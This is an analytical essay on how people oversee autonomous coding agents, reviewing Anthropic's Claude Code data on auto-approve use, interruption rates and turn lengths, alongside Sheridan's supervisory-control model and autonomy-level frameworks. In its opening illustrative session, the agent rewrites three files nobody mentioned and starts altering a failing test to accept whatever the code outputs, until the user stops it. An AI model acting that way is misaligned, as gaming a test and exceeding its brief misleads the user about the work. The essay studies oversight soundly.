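# Human trust and oversight of autonomous AI agents: why users grant more freedom over time yet intervene more often

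## What does a person decide when an AI agent does the work?

As people gain experience with an AI agent, they more often let it act without asking for approval, and they also interrupt it more often. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) documented both changes in usage records from Claude Code, the company's Claude-based programming agent.

An agent is an AI system that uses tools, such as running commands or sending messages, to pursue a goal over several steps. Researchers have not agreed on one definition. Anthropic quotes a shorter one from the programmer Simon Willison, a system that "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal." Because an agent has tools, its mistakes can take effect immediately, such as by changing a file or sending a message, whereas a chatbot's wrong answer has no effect until somebody acts on it.

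### A session with a coding agent

Suppose a developer maintains an online shop, and one of its automated tests fails because it expects a basket to cost 19.99 but the program computes 20.00. She opens a coding agent and tells it to fix the failing test. This starts a session, which is one continuous conversation with the agent, and the first turn within it. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or the user interrupts it.

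The agent reads the test and then the pricing code. Each of these is a tool call, a single action through a tool. Next it needs to run the test, and a permission prompt appears, which lets the user allow or refuse one action before the agent carries it out. At the time of the study, Claude Code showed these prompts by default before it ran a command or modified a file, as Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains. She allows the command. The total is a cent too high, and the agent stops to ask whether the shop should round each price or only the sum. When an agent stops on its own to ask the user something, that is a clarification question, and here it ends the first turn.

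She answers, "Only the sum," and the second turn begins. After a few more permission prompts, she switches on auto-approve, which lets the agent act without asking permission. The agent corrects the rounding, then rewrites three neighbouring files that she never mentioned and starts changing the test so that it will accept whatever the program computes. She presses the stop key, and this interruption ends the second turn.

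In the third turn, the agent follows her correction, restores the neighbouring files, runs the test again and finishes. She reads the changed lines before she accepts them.

Pressing the stop key was also an intervention, a broader term for any act by which a person stops, refuses or corrects an agent. If she had refused the request to run the test, that would have been an intervention but not an interruption. The clarification question counts as neither, because the agent stopped the work itself. In the finding about Claude Code, experience means the number of sessions a person has had with the agent since signing up.

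### Before, during and after

With approval, the user judges one proposed step before the agent takes it. Refusing takes little except attention, which she has to give again at the next prompt. Under automated approval, which Anthropic calls auto mode in Claude Code, software decides whether each action may go ahead. Monitoring takes place while the agent works. The user gets no prompts, so she has to notice trouble herself, and if she looks away, the agent continues as if she had consented. Review comes after the work is complete, when she can run the result and compare it with what she asked for. A developer can still discard a bad edit then, but it is too late to undo some actions, such as emailing a customer.

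The same person can oversee an agent strictly at one stage of its work and loosely at another. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) reports interviews with 17 developers, 12 of them at the large technology company where the researchers work. One participant, P17, spent a lot of time configuring the agent in advance and afterwards read and approved every line of code, but relied on rough signs of trouble, such as an abnormally long run, while the agent was working. Most of the 17 rarely watched an agent in real time. Dhanorkar and colleagues suspect this is because the developers had split the work into small pieces, so a glance or a check of the final output seemed enough.

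Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026), in *The Work Behind Delegation*, observed 19 developers on tasks from their own projects and found a similar split. One developer did other work or watched YouTube while the agent ran, then counted how many acceptance tests passed and tried out the new feature by hand. So a user who switches off permission prompts has relaxed one kind of oversight, but not necessarily the others.

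### Sheridan's supervisor

Engineers were dividing work this way long before language models. Thomas Sheridan, a professor of engineering and applied psychology at MIT, worked on what he called supervisory control, in which a person directs and oversees a machine that carries out the task by itself. The idea came partly from the problem of delay. An operator on Earth who steers a machine on the Moon sees the result of each movement late, and so has to move, wait, look and move again. The early lunar probe Surveyor showed this problem clearly, as Sheridan recounts in *Teleoperation, Telepresence, and Telerobotics*. With supervisory control, the operator sends a goal instead, and a computer at the far end does the fine steering with its own sensors.

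Autopilots and industrial robots put people in much the same position as AI agents do. *Forty-five years of man-machine systems* (2020), Sheridan's essay on the period from 1940 to 1985, reports that factory robots did well at spot welding and paint spraying. But for small production runs, teaching the robot each new task was a costly bottleneck, and a person might still have to stand by in case something went wrong. Sheridan compares the operator's role to that of a supervisor with a human subordinate.

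The supervisor's work, in the version of his account from which Park and colleagues start, has five stages:

- **Plan:** understand the process and settle the goals, the constraints and the overall strategy.
- **Teach:** turn the plan into instructions that the machine can execute.
- **Monitor:** observe the execution and judge whether it is on course.
- **Intervene:** revise the instructions, or take more direct control.
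- **Learn:** reflect on what happened and carry it into the next plan.

Two loops connect the stages. In the short loop, a person intervenes and then returns to teaching, as the shop developer did when she stopped the agent and told it to restore the files. In the long loop, a person intervenes, learns from what happened, and then makes the next plan. The developer will complete the long loop tomorrow if she starts her next session by naming the files that are off limits, or decides that test runs no longer need her permission. Anthropic's finding concerns the long loop, since it compares people who have completed it a few times with people who have completed it hundreds of times.

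*Interaction of Human Cognitive Models and Computer-based Models in Supervisory Control* (Sheridan, 1984) lists six functions, with discovering that the machine has failed or finished as a separate function between monitoring and intervening. The separation is useful because noticing a failure is different from acting on it. According to *The psychodynamics of human-machine interaction*, a handbook chapter, the operator must estimate the state of the system and judge whether it needs any human skill before deciding to intervene. If a user doesn't interrupt an agent's turn, then, the agent may have done well, the user may have seen a flaw and let it pass, or she may not have looked.

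Sheridan's older account doesn't fully fit AI agents. The machines he described mostly carried out goals or instructions that a person had specified, while a coding agent also chooses how to reach the goal. Park and colleagues therefore revise the stages for coding agents.

### Five roles for the user

Products differ in how much supervision they leave to the user. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) distinguish five user roles in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, ordered from the least autonomous agent to the most. To show that the roles do not depend on how capable the agent is, they keep the model, tools and computer the same and repeat one request at every level, for help working out how generative AI has affected the American economy since ChatGPT came out in 2022.

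| Level | Role of the user | Who does what | The same request at this level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The user plans and directs; the agent helps on demand | The user searches and reads; the agent suggests queries, summarises reports and completes lines of code |
| 2 | Collaborator | Both plan and both work; the user can take over at any time | The user edits the agent's draft plan, hands over the reading and keeps the data analysis |
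| 3 | Consultant | The agent leads and asks for expertise and preferences | The user comments on the plan and points to literature that deserves a closer look |
| 4 | Approver | The agent turns to the user only when it meets a blocker or a consequential step | The user supplies a password and confirms the format of the report |
| 5 | Observer | The agent decides everything; the user has a log and an emergency off-switch | The user receives a finished report |

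Such scales have a long history. Sheridan and his colleague Verplank drew up one with ten levels for the remote control of undersea machines. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) describes their scale, then adopts the five roles as its own measure of autonomy.

Users rarely stay in one of the table's roles for a whole session. The shop developer was an approver when she allowed the test run and something like a consultant when she settled the rounding. After she switched on auto-approve, she could still stop the agent, correct it and send it back to work. An observer can only read the log and shut off all activity. Auto-approve therefore removes the approver's routine task without making the user an observer in this sense. If she leaves the room, however, she can neither watch the agent nor use the stop key.

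### Trust and reliance

Growing use of auto-approve shows that people rely on agents more, but not necessarily that they trust them more. Relying on an agent means letting it work, and people can do that for reasons other than trust, the belief that it will do well. One developer interviewed by Dhanorkar and colleagues builds many prototypes and is content to let the agent "just run wild" where the design does not matter. The developer can rely on the agent with little trust in it because bad code in a throwaway demo does almost no harm.

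Tiredness is another cause. Anthropic describes approval fatigue among Claude Code users, who stop paying close attention to what they approve after a lot of clicking. This is a form of habituation, in which people pay less attention to a prompt or warning they see repeatedly. A user in that state gives up little oversight when she turns on auto-approve, because she had already stopped reading the prompts.

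A person can also have reasons other than distrust to check an agent's work closely. P17 read every line partly because colleagues rely on P17 to know exactly how the code works when they make decisions about integrating it. P17 would still have that duty even with great confidence in the agent.

In *Automation*, an undated short essay, Sheridan lists reliability, robustness, familiarity and understandability among the things that make up trust in a machine. He also includes the user's dependence on the machine, which is closer to reliance. A study of usage records needs to keep trust and reliance separate, because a log records which setting a user chose, what they clicked and when they interrupted, but not the beliefs behind those actions.

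Auto-approve use rises gradually from roughly 20% of sessions among newer users to over 40% among very experienced ones, which Anthropic takes to suggest that trust builds steadily. That is a reasonable guess, though weariness with prompts would probably build gradually too. Anthropic also notes that everyone started on manual approval by default, so part of the rise may come from users adjusting the settings to their preferences. Interruptions are no more reliable as a measure of distrust, since people also stop Claude Code because it hangs or because they already have the help they wanted. To learn what users believe, a researcher has to ask them or run an experiment that changes their reasons for trust while holding their other motives constant.

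### Autonomy belongs to the deployment

Nobody could tell how autonomous the shop developer's agent was by looking at the model alone. If the model had not asked about rounding, it would have carried on through the end of the first turn. If the product had no auto-approve, it would have shown a prompt before the agent rewrote the first of the neighbouring files. If the user had gone to lunch, they would have come back to three needless rewrites and a test that passed for the wrong reason. Anthropic therefore treats autonomy as a characteristic of a deployment, which depends on the model's behaviour, the product's design and how the user oversees the agent.

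An agent's autonomy is separate from its capability. Feng and colleagues point out that an agent that scores well on benchmarks still has low autonomy if it must consult its user before each action, while a much weaker agent can work alone on a simple, well-defined task. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of criteria and benchmarks, adopts the same distinction. Feng and colleagues also distinguish autonomy from agency, the capacity to form an intention and act on it. A narrow set of tools restricts agency. In their example, an agent that can only call a calculator but does large volumes of sums unsupervised in the background has high autonomy and low agency. Such an agent can presumably do little harm.

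Feng and colleagues differ from Anthropic over who sets an agent's level of autonomy. They argue that it can be a deliberate design decision by the developer, and they propose autonomy certificates, in which an outside body would state the highest level at which an agent may operate with given tools in a given environment. In Anthropic's account, the user also helps set the level. The Claude Code records tend to support this, since people using the same product came to grant it quite different amounts of freedom. A certificate could still be useful, but for a product with an auto-approve switch it would have to cover the most permissive setting, and it would not show how many people use that setting or whether they watch the agent when they do.

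Tests before release leave the same gap, because the eventual users take no part in them. Anthropic therefore argues for post-deployment monitoring, which means collecting and studying data on how an agent behaves and how people supervise it once the public uses it.

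## What do the Claude Code records show about new and experienced users?

Anthropic can follow a Claude Code user from one session to the next, but it can't reliably do this for agents that other companies build on its models. Its study of 18 February 2026 used this ability to compare people at different points in their history with Claude Code. The comparison covers only interactive sessions, in which a person converses with the agent, and not other use, such as runs started by a script. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), a follow-up from June with the same restriction, describes non-interactive use as a substantial share of activity.

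### Who is on the curves

Anthropic based the experience curves on all interactive use by people who signed up after 19 September 2025, presumably so that it could count each person's sessions from the first. Publication came 152 days after that date, so the "experienced" users are heavy users who had signed up at most five months earlier. Anyone who had reached 750 sessions had averaged about five a day.

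Anthropic does not say that it followed the same individuals along the curve. People who quit after ten sessions appear only among the new users. Some of the difference between new and experienced users could therefore have existed from the start, if people who went on to use Claude Code five times a day already interrupted more in their first week. Charting only the users who eventually reached 750 sessions would settle this, and Anthropic has the records to do it.

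### The two curves

| What Anthropic counted | Unit | Newer users | Experienced users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full auto-approve | Share of sessions | Roughly 20%, below 50 sessions | Over 40%, by 750 sessions |
| Interruptions | Share of turns | 5%, at around 10 sessions | Around 9%, at no stated number of sessions |

The two rows use different units and different points of experience, so their figures can't be compared directly. In its June follow-up, Anthropic put a typical session at about four turns. If interruptions fell on turns at random, about 19% of four-turn sessions would have at least one interruption at a rate of 5% per turn, and about 31% at a rate of 9%. Real interruptions probably cluster in sessions that go badly, which would lower both figures. Either way, most short sessions have no interruptions, even among experienced users.

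Experienced users stop the agent nine times in a hundred turns, compared with five for new users. The increase of four percentage points is small, but it noticeably changes how somebody works, though it is still far from constant supervision. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, a news report on the study, called the rise slight and said that experienced users "don't intervene much more often."

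Anthropic smoothed both lines with LOWESS, which fits a small regression around each point and gives the nearest data the most weight. The bandwidth was 0.15, so each fit uses the nearest 15% of the data. This removes jitter, but it would also blur a sudden change, such as many people switching on auto-approve at around their thirtieth session. The horizontal axis is logarithmic, with 10 to 100 sessions taking up as much room as 100 to 1,000, so a steady climb means that habits change fast at first and then more slowly with each further session. The average use of auto-approve rises gradually, but an individual user could have changed the setting once and left it.

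The interruption chart also has a shaded band, a 95% Wilson score interval, which is a standard way of putting a range around a proportion. If users interrupted a share p of n turns, and z is 1.96, the ends of the range are

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

If 5% of 1,000 turns are interrupted, the uncertainty range is 3.8% to 6.5%. With 100,000 turns, it narrows to between 4.9% and 5.1%. The formula treats every turn as independent, but turns by one person tend to resemble each other. A few very heavy users may supply most of the turns at the far end of the curve, in which case the true uncertainty is wider than the band. In the regressions for its June follow-up, Anthropic allowed for this by clustering the standard errors by user. It mentions no such correction in the caption of the February chart.

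Even without it, the intervals widen at high session counts. Anthropic expects the interruption rate to level off once people settle into a style of oversight and thinks this may already be happening among the most experienced users, but the intervals there are too wide to tell.

A bigger gap in the published figures is that Anthropic averages auto-approve and interruptions separately and does not split the interruptions by whether auto-approve was on. Anthropic interprets the figures as showing that people move from approving each step to watching and stepping in. The charts would look the same if the people who stopped approving each step were not the ones who started interrupting, though it is natural to assume, as Anthropic does, that they were.

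### What counts as an interruption

Anthropic writes that users can interrupt Claude's work to give feedback. Its article doesn't define an interruption more exactly or specify whether refusing a permission prompt counts as one, though it points to a PDF appendix for details of method. In Claude Code, refusing a prompt and stopping the agent are separate acts, and users could stop the agent at any time, according to *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a survey of deployed agents.

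If refusing an approval prompt counts as an interruption, newer users' 5% interruption rate would include refusals that people on full auto-approve can't make. Newer users see the most prompts, so leaving out refusals would lower their rate the most. Stops during the work itself would then rise more steeply with experience than the curve does.

If refusals don't count as interruptions, a developer who refuses to let the agent delete a folder adds nothing to the figures, but she adds one interruption if she has auto-approve on and stops the deletion two seconds in. Part of the rise would then consist of the same objections made later. The total of refusals and interruptions, which Anthropic does not publish, could be flat or even falling.

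The "full auto-approve" category is also imprecise, because Claude Code users can write rules that exempt particular kinds of command from the prompts. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written at least one such rule for shell commands by June 2026. Most of them had exempted an interpreter such as Python. Anthropic considers this essentially equivalent to allowing any command, since an agent that may run any Python script can do almost anything. If people already had similar rules in late 2025, many sessions outside the full auto-approve category would have run with few prompts, and the 20% and 40% figures would understate how much freedom people gave the agent.

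According to the same page, 25% of interactive sessions started in a mode that bypasses permissions as of June 2026. That is between the February figures for newer and experienced users, as expected for an average across all users, though the two measures may not match exactly.

### Why people pressed stop

To find out why people interrupt, Anthropic took a sample of 500,000 interruptions. Claude analysed each one together with the surrounding session and grouped similar reasons, and the researchers merged some closely related groups and edited their names. The most common reasons were:

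- to provide missing technical context or corrections (32%)
- Claude was slow, hanging or excessive (17%)
- the user had received enough help to go on alone (7%)
- the user wanted to take the next step personally, such as testing or deploying (7%)
- to change the requirements in the middle of the task (5%)

These add up to 68%. Anthropic notes that the list is not exhaustive, so nearly a third of interruptions have no published reason.

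The largest group combines two different kinds of interruption. A user might stop the agent to add something they forgot to mention, such as that the database moved last week, or to correct a mistake, such as rewriting the wrong function. Only the second kind is relevant to how well people catch an agent's mistakes, and the published figure doesn't show how common it is. In the third and fourth groups, which together make up 14% of all interruptions, the user stopped the agent because it had already helped enough.

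Anthropic does not break down the reasons for interruptions by user experience. If the mix of reasons were the same at every level of experience, interruptions for context or corrections would rise from about 1.6% of turns to about 2.9%. But the whole increase in interruptions could in principle come from experienced users losing patience with slow runs, which would have little to do with oversight.

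Claude classified the reasons people stopped the agent, and some of its classifications may be wrong. Privacy constraints kept the researchers from inspecting the underlying conversations by hand, so they checked the classifications against internal data where they could. When a person presses stop and types nothing, Claude has very little to interpret. Its errors can also be biased in one direction. When the researchers hand-checked a different classification in the same study, they found that Claude sometimes reported human involvement where there was none. The percentages are good enough to show that people stop an agent for many reasons, but I would not rely on differences of a few points between them.

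### How long the agent works before it stops

Anthropic found that the median turn lasts around 45 seconds, and that this figure stayed between 40 and 55 seconds over the months before publication. Nearly every percentile below the 99th was about as stable.

The change was in the very longest turns. The 99.9th percentile, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, grew from under 25 minutes around the beginning of October 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026. These figures are seven-day rolling averages over all interactive use, regardless of when users signed up. The 99.9th percentile fell somewhat from mid-January. Anthropic suggests that the user base, which doubled between January and mid-February, had become more varied, and that people returning from the holidays had moved from hobby projects to more tightly limited work tasks.

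Several factors affect turn length, as Anthropic acknowledges. The same job takes a shorter turn if the model is faster or if the agent hands parts of it to subagents, helper agents that can work at the same time. More ambitious tasks make turns longer. The chart shows the combined effect in a population that was changing from month to month.

Data from outside Anthropic are broadly similar. *SWE-chat* (2026), a study of real users' coding-agent sessions, found that the 99.9th percentile of Claude Code turn length was 55 minutes. Users in the study interrupted 3.5% to 5.2% of turns, depending on how much of the coding they left to the agent, a rate close to Anthropic's figure for newer users.

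*AI Agent Autonomy*, a report by the software-analytics company Jellyfish on its own Claude Code telemetry from spring 2026, gives a median turn length of one minute and a 99.9th percentile of 94 minutes. Its formula adds a minute to every turn, so none can be shorter than that, and it counts time when the agent was idle. Jellyfish also looked at a few of the longest runs. One agent had run for over three hours because it was waiting for an automated build-and-test process to finish, and another was just checking something every ten minutes. A long turn may therefore contain very little work, and the user may have granted the agent very little freedom.

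### The claim of a deployment overhang

Anthropic infers from the lengthening turns, and from figures on its own staff, that there is a "deployment overhang", meaning that models could handle more autonomy than they exercise in practice. If capability alone set turn length, the longest turns should have jumped at every model release. They grew smoothly instead, so Anthropic concludes that other factors contributed, such as growing trust, more ambitious tasks and product improvements, and that existing models could already have handled longer turns.

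The smooth growth is decent evidence that new models were not the only cause, but weaker evidence that the agent had unused capacity. Product improvements also raise what the agent can do, because Claude Code gives the model its tools, manages its context and runs its commands. In its documentation, Anthropic says this layer turns a language model into a capable coding agent. If users adopt a new model over several weeks, that would also smooth out any jump the model caused.

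The longest durations do sometimes jump after a new model is released. In the telemetry of *AI Agent Autonomy*, the 99.9th percentile duration held at 70 to 100 minutes under Claude Opus 4.6. Under Opus 4.7, the next model, it started lower, spiked above 150 minutes during early adoption and settled near 90 by late April. This is only one release and one vendor's customers, but it fits poorly with the idea that users take little notice of what a new model can do.

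Anthropic also compares its turn lengths with measurements from METR, an organisation that tests how difficult a task AI systems can complete. METR's "time horizon" is the time a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. In February, Anthropic cited a horizon of nearly five hours for Claude Opus 4.5, compared with a 99.9th percentile turn of about 42 minutes. *SWE-chat*, published in April, cites a METR horizon of 12 hours, compared with its own figure of 55 minutes.

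The two kinds of hours measure different things, so the large gap between them can mislead. If an agent takes 20 minutes to do a job that would take a programmer five hours, the user has made use of a five-hour horizon in a 20-minute turn. METR's tests also involve no user and no real consequences. Failing half the time is acceptable in a test, but few people would leave an agent alone with a live payment system at that failure rate. Real jobs also often run over several turns, with questions and corrections between them.

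Anthropic concedes most of this. It says the metrics are not directly comparable and adds in a footnote that it does not attempt to reason across them. Yet in the main text it says that together they suggest people give models less latitude than the models can handle. The position in the footnote is sounder. Demonstrating such an overhang would require giving the same agent the same tasks under tight and loose supervision and showing that the results were no worse under loose supervision.

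### Fewer interventions among Anthropic's own staff

The study found that the average number of human interventions in Anthropic's internal Claude Code sessions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, which seems to contradict the rising interruptions. Over the same period, the success rate on the most challenging tasks doubled. Claude sorted the sessions into four levels of complexity, of which these tasks were the hardest, and judged whether each session had succeeded. Anthropic does not give the success rates, so the increase could have been from 10% to 20% or from 40% to 80%.

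The public and internal figures probably don't contradict each other. The public curves compare people with different numbers of sessions behind them, while the internal figures compare one company's staff in August with its staff in December, after the product and the work had changed. The public curves also measure interventions per turn, while the internal figures measure them per session. If an average session had shrunk from 60 turns to 30 (invented numbers), a fall from 5.4 to 3.3 interventions per session would be a rise from 9% to 11% of turns.

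Anthropic's internal "interventions" are also very unlikely to be the same measure as the interruptions in the public chart. At the public rates, a typical four-turn session would contain between 0.2 and 0.4 interruptions, roughly a tenth of even the lower internal figure. Either staff sessions were many times longer than other users' sessions, or the internal count also includes refusals, corrections and other ways of steering the agent.

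If the internal decline reflects a better agent, the rise in interruptions among experienced public users is slightly more striking. Someone who signed up after 19 September could reach 750 sessions only late in the study, when the agent had improved. Heavy users would then have interrupted more often even though they had less reason to.

### What Anthropic has published since

The June follow-up draws on about 400,000 interactive sessions by some 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. Anthropic had Claude rate each person's expertise in the task at hand rather than their experience with Claude Code, so a senior engineer asking a first question about the programming language Rust counts as a beginner. A prompt led to about five agent actions in typical novice sessions and about twelve in expert sessions. This resembles the greater freedom that experienced users give the agent,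 but knowing a subject is different from having spent months with an agent. The data also cannot show whether experts correct the agent more, because Claude treated a habit of correcting it as one sign of expertise.

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, from September 2026, introduces measures of how well the company can oversee and intervene in what agents do on its own systems, but these do not continue the earlier count of interventions per session. In October, the business magazine Inc. Russia summarised another Anthropic report, which found that agents in staff members' Claude sessions spend 80% of the time waiting for a person to respond. If the summary is accurate, human attention is now scarce there, and a low number of interventions could as easily mean that people are busy elsewhere as that the agent needs no help.

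All the internal and experience figures come from Anthropic, which makes and sells the agent, and they cover a single product that people use overwhelmingly for programming. Outsiders cannot rerun the analysis. Anthropic also uses it to draw a conclusion that suits its business, that rules requiring a human to approve every action would create friction without necessarily making anyone safer. These are further reasons to ask for the missing breakdowns by individual user and by approval setting, though they are not evidence that the figures are wrong.

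Repeating the February study unchanged would no longer measure the same behavior. Its users started with manual approval and had to choose to give it up. Anthropic has since made auto mode the default on its Pro, Max, Ultra and Team plans, so many new users no longer start with manual approval.

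## Why can automatic approval and interruptions rise together?

A user interrupts an agent only if something gives her a reason to, she is looking at the time, she notices it, and she decides that stopping is better than waiting. For a single turn,

P(interruption) = P(reason) × P(looking) × P(noticing) × P(stopping)

where each probability assumes that the conditions before it hold. The rise among Claude Code users from 5% to 9% of turns could come from any of the four. It is even compatible with less watching. If experienced users looked at the agent a quarter less often but had 2.4 times as many reasons to step in, their interruption rate would still be 1.8 times as high.

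Anthropic suggests four of the explanations in the table. Its way of counting doesn't rule out two others, longer turns and differences between people who stay and people who quit. Several could be true at once.

| Explanation | What the records should show if it is right | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Control moves from before an action to during it | The same person interrupts more after switching on auto-approve | Interruption rates are equal under both settings |
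| Experienced users spot trouble better | On comparable work, they stop more of the turns that are going wrong, and stop them sooner | Their extra stops fall on sound work as often as on faulty work |
| Experienced users take on harder tasks | The agent's own questions also become more frequent with experience | The whole rise remains among tasks of equal difficulty |
| Longer turns leave more time to interrupt | Interruptions per minute of work stay flat | The rate per minute rises as much as the rate per turn |
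| People who stay differ from people who quit | Future heavy users already interrupt more in their first sessions | Individual users go from about 5% to about 9% |
| Everyone starts on manual approval | People who start without prompts show little change in either habit | Their interruptions also start near 5% and climb |

### Moving control from before the action to during it

Anthropic mainly attributes the pattern to a change in how people supervise. A new user who sees a bad command in a permission prompt can refuse it, so she has little need to interrupt the agent. An experienced user who has switched off the prompts has to notice the same command while the agent is working and interrupt to stop it.

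As an illustration, suppose that experience changes only how much work people auto-approve, and that the interruption rate under each setting never moves. Let m be the rate for manually approved turns and a the rate for auto-approved ones. If the auto-approved share goes from 20% to 40%, the two averages are

0.8m + 0.2a = 5%

0.6m + 0.4a = 9%

and the only solution is m = 1% and a = 21%. (Anthropic's 20% and 40% are shares of sessions, so applying them to turns is a simplification.)

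Those rates look too far apart. Doubling the auto-approved share can at most double the overall interruption rate, and only if nobody ever interrupts a manually approved turn. The observed rise is 1.8-fold, so the change of setting could explain all of it only if people almost never interrupted those turns. But people with prompts on also stop the agent when it hangs or when they forgot to mention something. If they stopped it in 3% of turns, the auto-approved rate would have to be 13% to give the newer users' average of 5%. Moving to 40% auto-approval would then raise the average to 7%, accounting for half the observed increase. The change of setting probably explains a good part of the rise, but not all of it.

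The default could explain why people changed the setting. Someone who wanted to work without prompts from the first day, but took forty sessions to find the setting, would be counted as using auto-approve more with experience even if her trust never changed. But the default affects interruptions only through the mix of settings, so it can't more than double them either.

Anthropic later made auto mode the default on several plans, which allows a rough test of whether the old default produced both curves. If it did, new users on those plans should interrupt more than 5% of turns from the start, and their rate should stay fairly level. The comparison will be imperfect because auto mode should block some bad actions that users would otherwise have to stop, and the models have changed since the study.

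### Longer turns

Time alone could produce the rise as well. For a second illustration, suppose a user has the same small chance of interrupting in every minute that the agent works, however experienced she is. If that chance is λ per minute, the probability that she interrupts a turn of t minutes is

1 − e^(−λt)

The interruption rate is 5% when λt is 0.0513 and 9% when λt is 0.0943. Turns about 1.84 times as long would therefore raise the rate from 5% to 9%, with no change in attention or skill. If a newcomer's turns lasted 45 seconds, an experienced user's would have to last about 83 seconds.

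The growth of the longest turns, which Anthropic emphasises, can't explain the rise in interruptions. Even if users interrupted every turn above the 99.9th percentile, the overall rate would go up by at most a tenth of a percentage point. Longer turns could explain the rise only if ordinary turns got longer. The median barely moved during the study, but it covers all users, and Anthropic expects a product with many newcomers to have stable turn lengths. Experienced users could have much longer turns without moving the median much, provided they accounted for a small share of all turns.

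A constant chance of interruption per minute is also unrealistic. A user who sees a bad plan may stop the agent within seconds, while one who suspects the agent has hung stops it only after a long wait.

### Harder tasks

Anthropic sorted half a million Claude Code sessions by the complexity of the goal and found that users interrupted more often on complex tasks. On its public API, which other companies use to build on Claude, a person appeared to be involved in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks but only 67% on highly complex ones, partly because approving each step becomes tedious when there are hundreds. Complex tasks therefore combine more interruptions with less control over individual actions, and Anthropic found the same combination as users gained experience.

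If experienced users bring harder tasks, difficulty might explain why both automatic approval and interruptions rise with experience. Anthropic also suggests that experience could explain an apparent effect of difficulty in its API data, since complex tasks may come disproportionately from experienced users, who grant more freedom anyway. Neither the comparison by experience nor the one by difficulty holds the other factor constant.

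People seem to hand over harder work over time. *How AI is transforming work at Anthropic* (Anthropic, 2025) draws on interviews with 53 of the company's engineers and researchers, many of whom described starting with simple tasks and gradually delegating more complex ones. One began with basic questions about the programming language Rust and later used Claude Code for all coding. The interviewees work for the company that sells Claude Code and were the first to respond, so they may be more enthusiastic than most users.

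One test of this explanation is whether the agent also asks experienced users more clarification questions. If harder tasks cause the rise in interruptions, questions should rise even faster, because in the sorted sessions they increased more steeply with complexity than interruptions did. However, experienced users may also give clearer instructions, which would leave the agent with less to ask and could hide the effect.

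### Better judgement or a lower threshold

Anthropic also suggests that experienced users have "more honed instincts" for when to step in. As an example of what such judgement can catch, one of its security engineers described a solution Claude had proposed as "really smart in the dangerous way", like something from a very talented junior engineer. But the engineer presumably learned to recognise that sort of mistake over years of security work. The interruption curve measures experience by the number of Claude Code sessions, and a senior engineer already has most of that security knowledge in her first session.

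A higher interruption rate can also come from people stopping the agent more readily without being any better at telling good work from bad. Suppose that 10% of turns are going wrong, and that new users stop 32% of those and 2% of the rest. They interrupt 5% of all turns. If experience raised the share of faulty turns they stop to 72%, the total would be 9%. It would also be 9% if they still stopped only 32% of the faulty turns but 6.4% of the sound ones. (All of these rates are invented, apart from the totals.)

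Stopping more readily may be sensible. After a few hundred sessions, a user knows that stopping the agent rarely ruins anything and that it can resume after a one-line correction, so she may interrupt to check a suspicion she would once have ignored. To distinguish this greater readiness to stop from better judgement, researchers would have to assess the turns users left alone as well as the ones they stopped.

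### People who stay and people who quit

The explanations above all depend on users changing, but both rates can also rise because light users quit. Suppose light users auto-approve 15% of their sessions and interrupt 4% of their turns, heavy users auto-approve 40% and interrupt 9%, and neither group ever changes its habits. If light users make up 80% of the people around the tenth session, the averages there are 20% and 5%. If they have all quit by session 750, the averages are 40% and 9%. These invented groups reproduce both curves without any learning, and the curves are smooth if the light users quit gradually.

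Lasting differences of this kind are realistic. In *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation* (Lee, 1992), people ran a simulated pasteurisation plant, either by hand or with three automatic controllers. A model based on trust, self-confidence and a personal bias for each operator accounted for between 60.9% and 86.5% of the variation in how much they used the controllers. In a further experiment, the personal biases matched the operators' general attitudes towards automation, so these attitudes affected how much operators used the controllers, in addition to their trust in them.

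Dropout could also have the opposite effect. People who have bad experiences with an agent probably interrupt it often and then stop using it. Losing them would lower the average interruption rate at higher session counts, so the typical user who stayed would have increased their interruptions by more than the published curve shows.

### Counting approvals as well as interruptions

An increase in interruptions does not mean more oversight, whatever caused it. In a hypothetical session with 20 turns and 40 actions that would normally need approval, a user who auto-approves 20% of the actions decides on the other 32 and interrupts once, making 33 decisions. If she auto-approves 40%, she decides on 24 and interrupts 1.8 times, making about 26 decisions. Her total decisions fall by more than a fifth, while her interruptions rise by 80%.

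A session of this size is probably long, since Anthropic's own staff averaged about four human turns per session in August 2025. But with the same percentages, total decisions fall in a session of any length that has more than one approvable action for every five turns.

The averages also obscure how much the approval settings differ. If the changing mix of settings explained the whole rise in interruptions, a user who approved everything manually would make about 40 decisions in this session, nearly all approvals, while the same user on full auto-approve would make about four, all interruptions.

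Anthropic reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts, and some of those approvals are probably automatic. We can instead count only interventions, the refusals and interruptions that change what the agent does. If users refuse 3% of prompts at every level of experience, and interruptions don't include refusals, the session has about 2.0 interventions at the lower level of auto-approval and 2.5 at the higher one. In this example, people make fewer decisions but intervene more often. Which change matters more for safety depends on how carefully they read the prompts they approved.

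Anthropic concludes that the rise in both automatic approval and interruptions indicates "some form of active monitoring". The interruptions partly support this, since someone who interrupts must have been paying attention at that moment. But experienced users don't interrupt 91% of turns, and there is no record of whether anyone was watching during those turns.

### The fall over time inside Anthropic

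Among Anthropic's own staff, interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025. Counting per session instead of per turn is unlikely to explain the whole decline. If staff interventions per turn had risen 1.8-fold, as interruptions did on the public curve, sessions would have needed about two thirds fewer turns to produce that drop.

Staff use had changed in this direction earlier in the year, though less dramatically. Anthropic compared 200,000 internal Claude Code transcripts from February and August 2025. The average number of human turns per transcript fell from 6.2 to 4.1, while the longest chain of tool calls without human input grew from 9.8 to 21.2. The average complexity of the tasks rose from 3.2 to 3.8 on a five-point scale. Harder tasks therefore do not always bring more human input, because improvements to the agent over the same period can outweigh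 the added difficulty.

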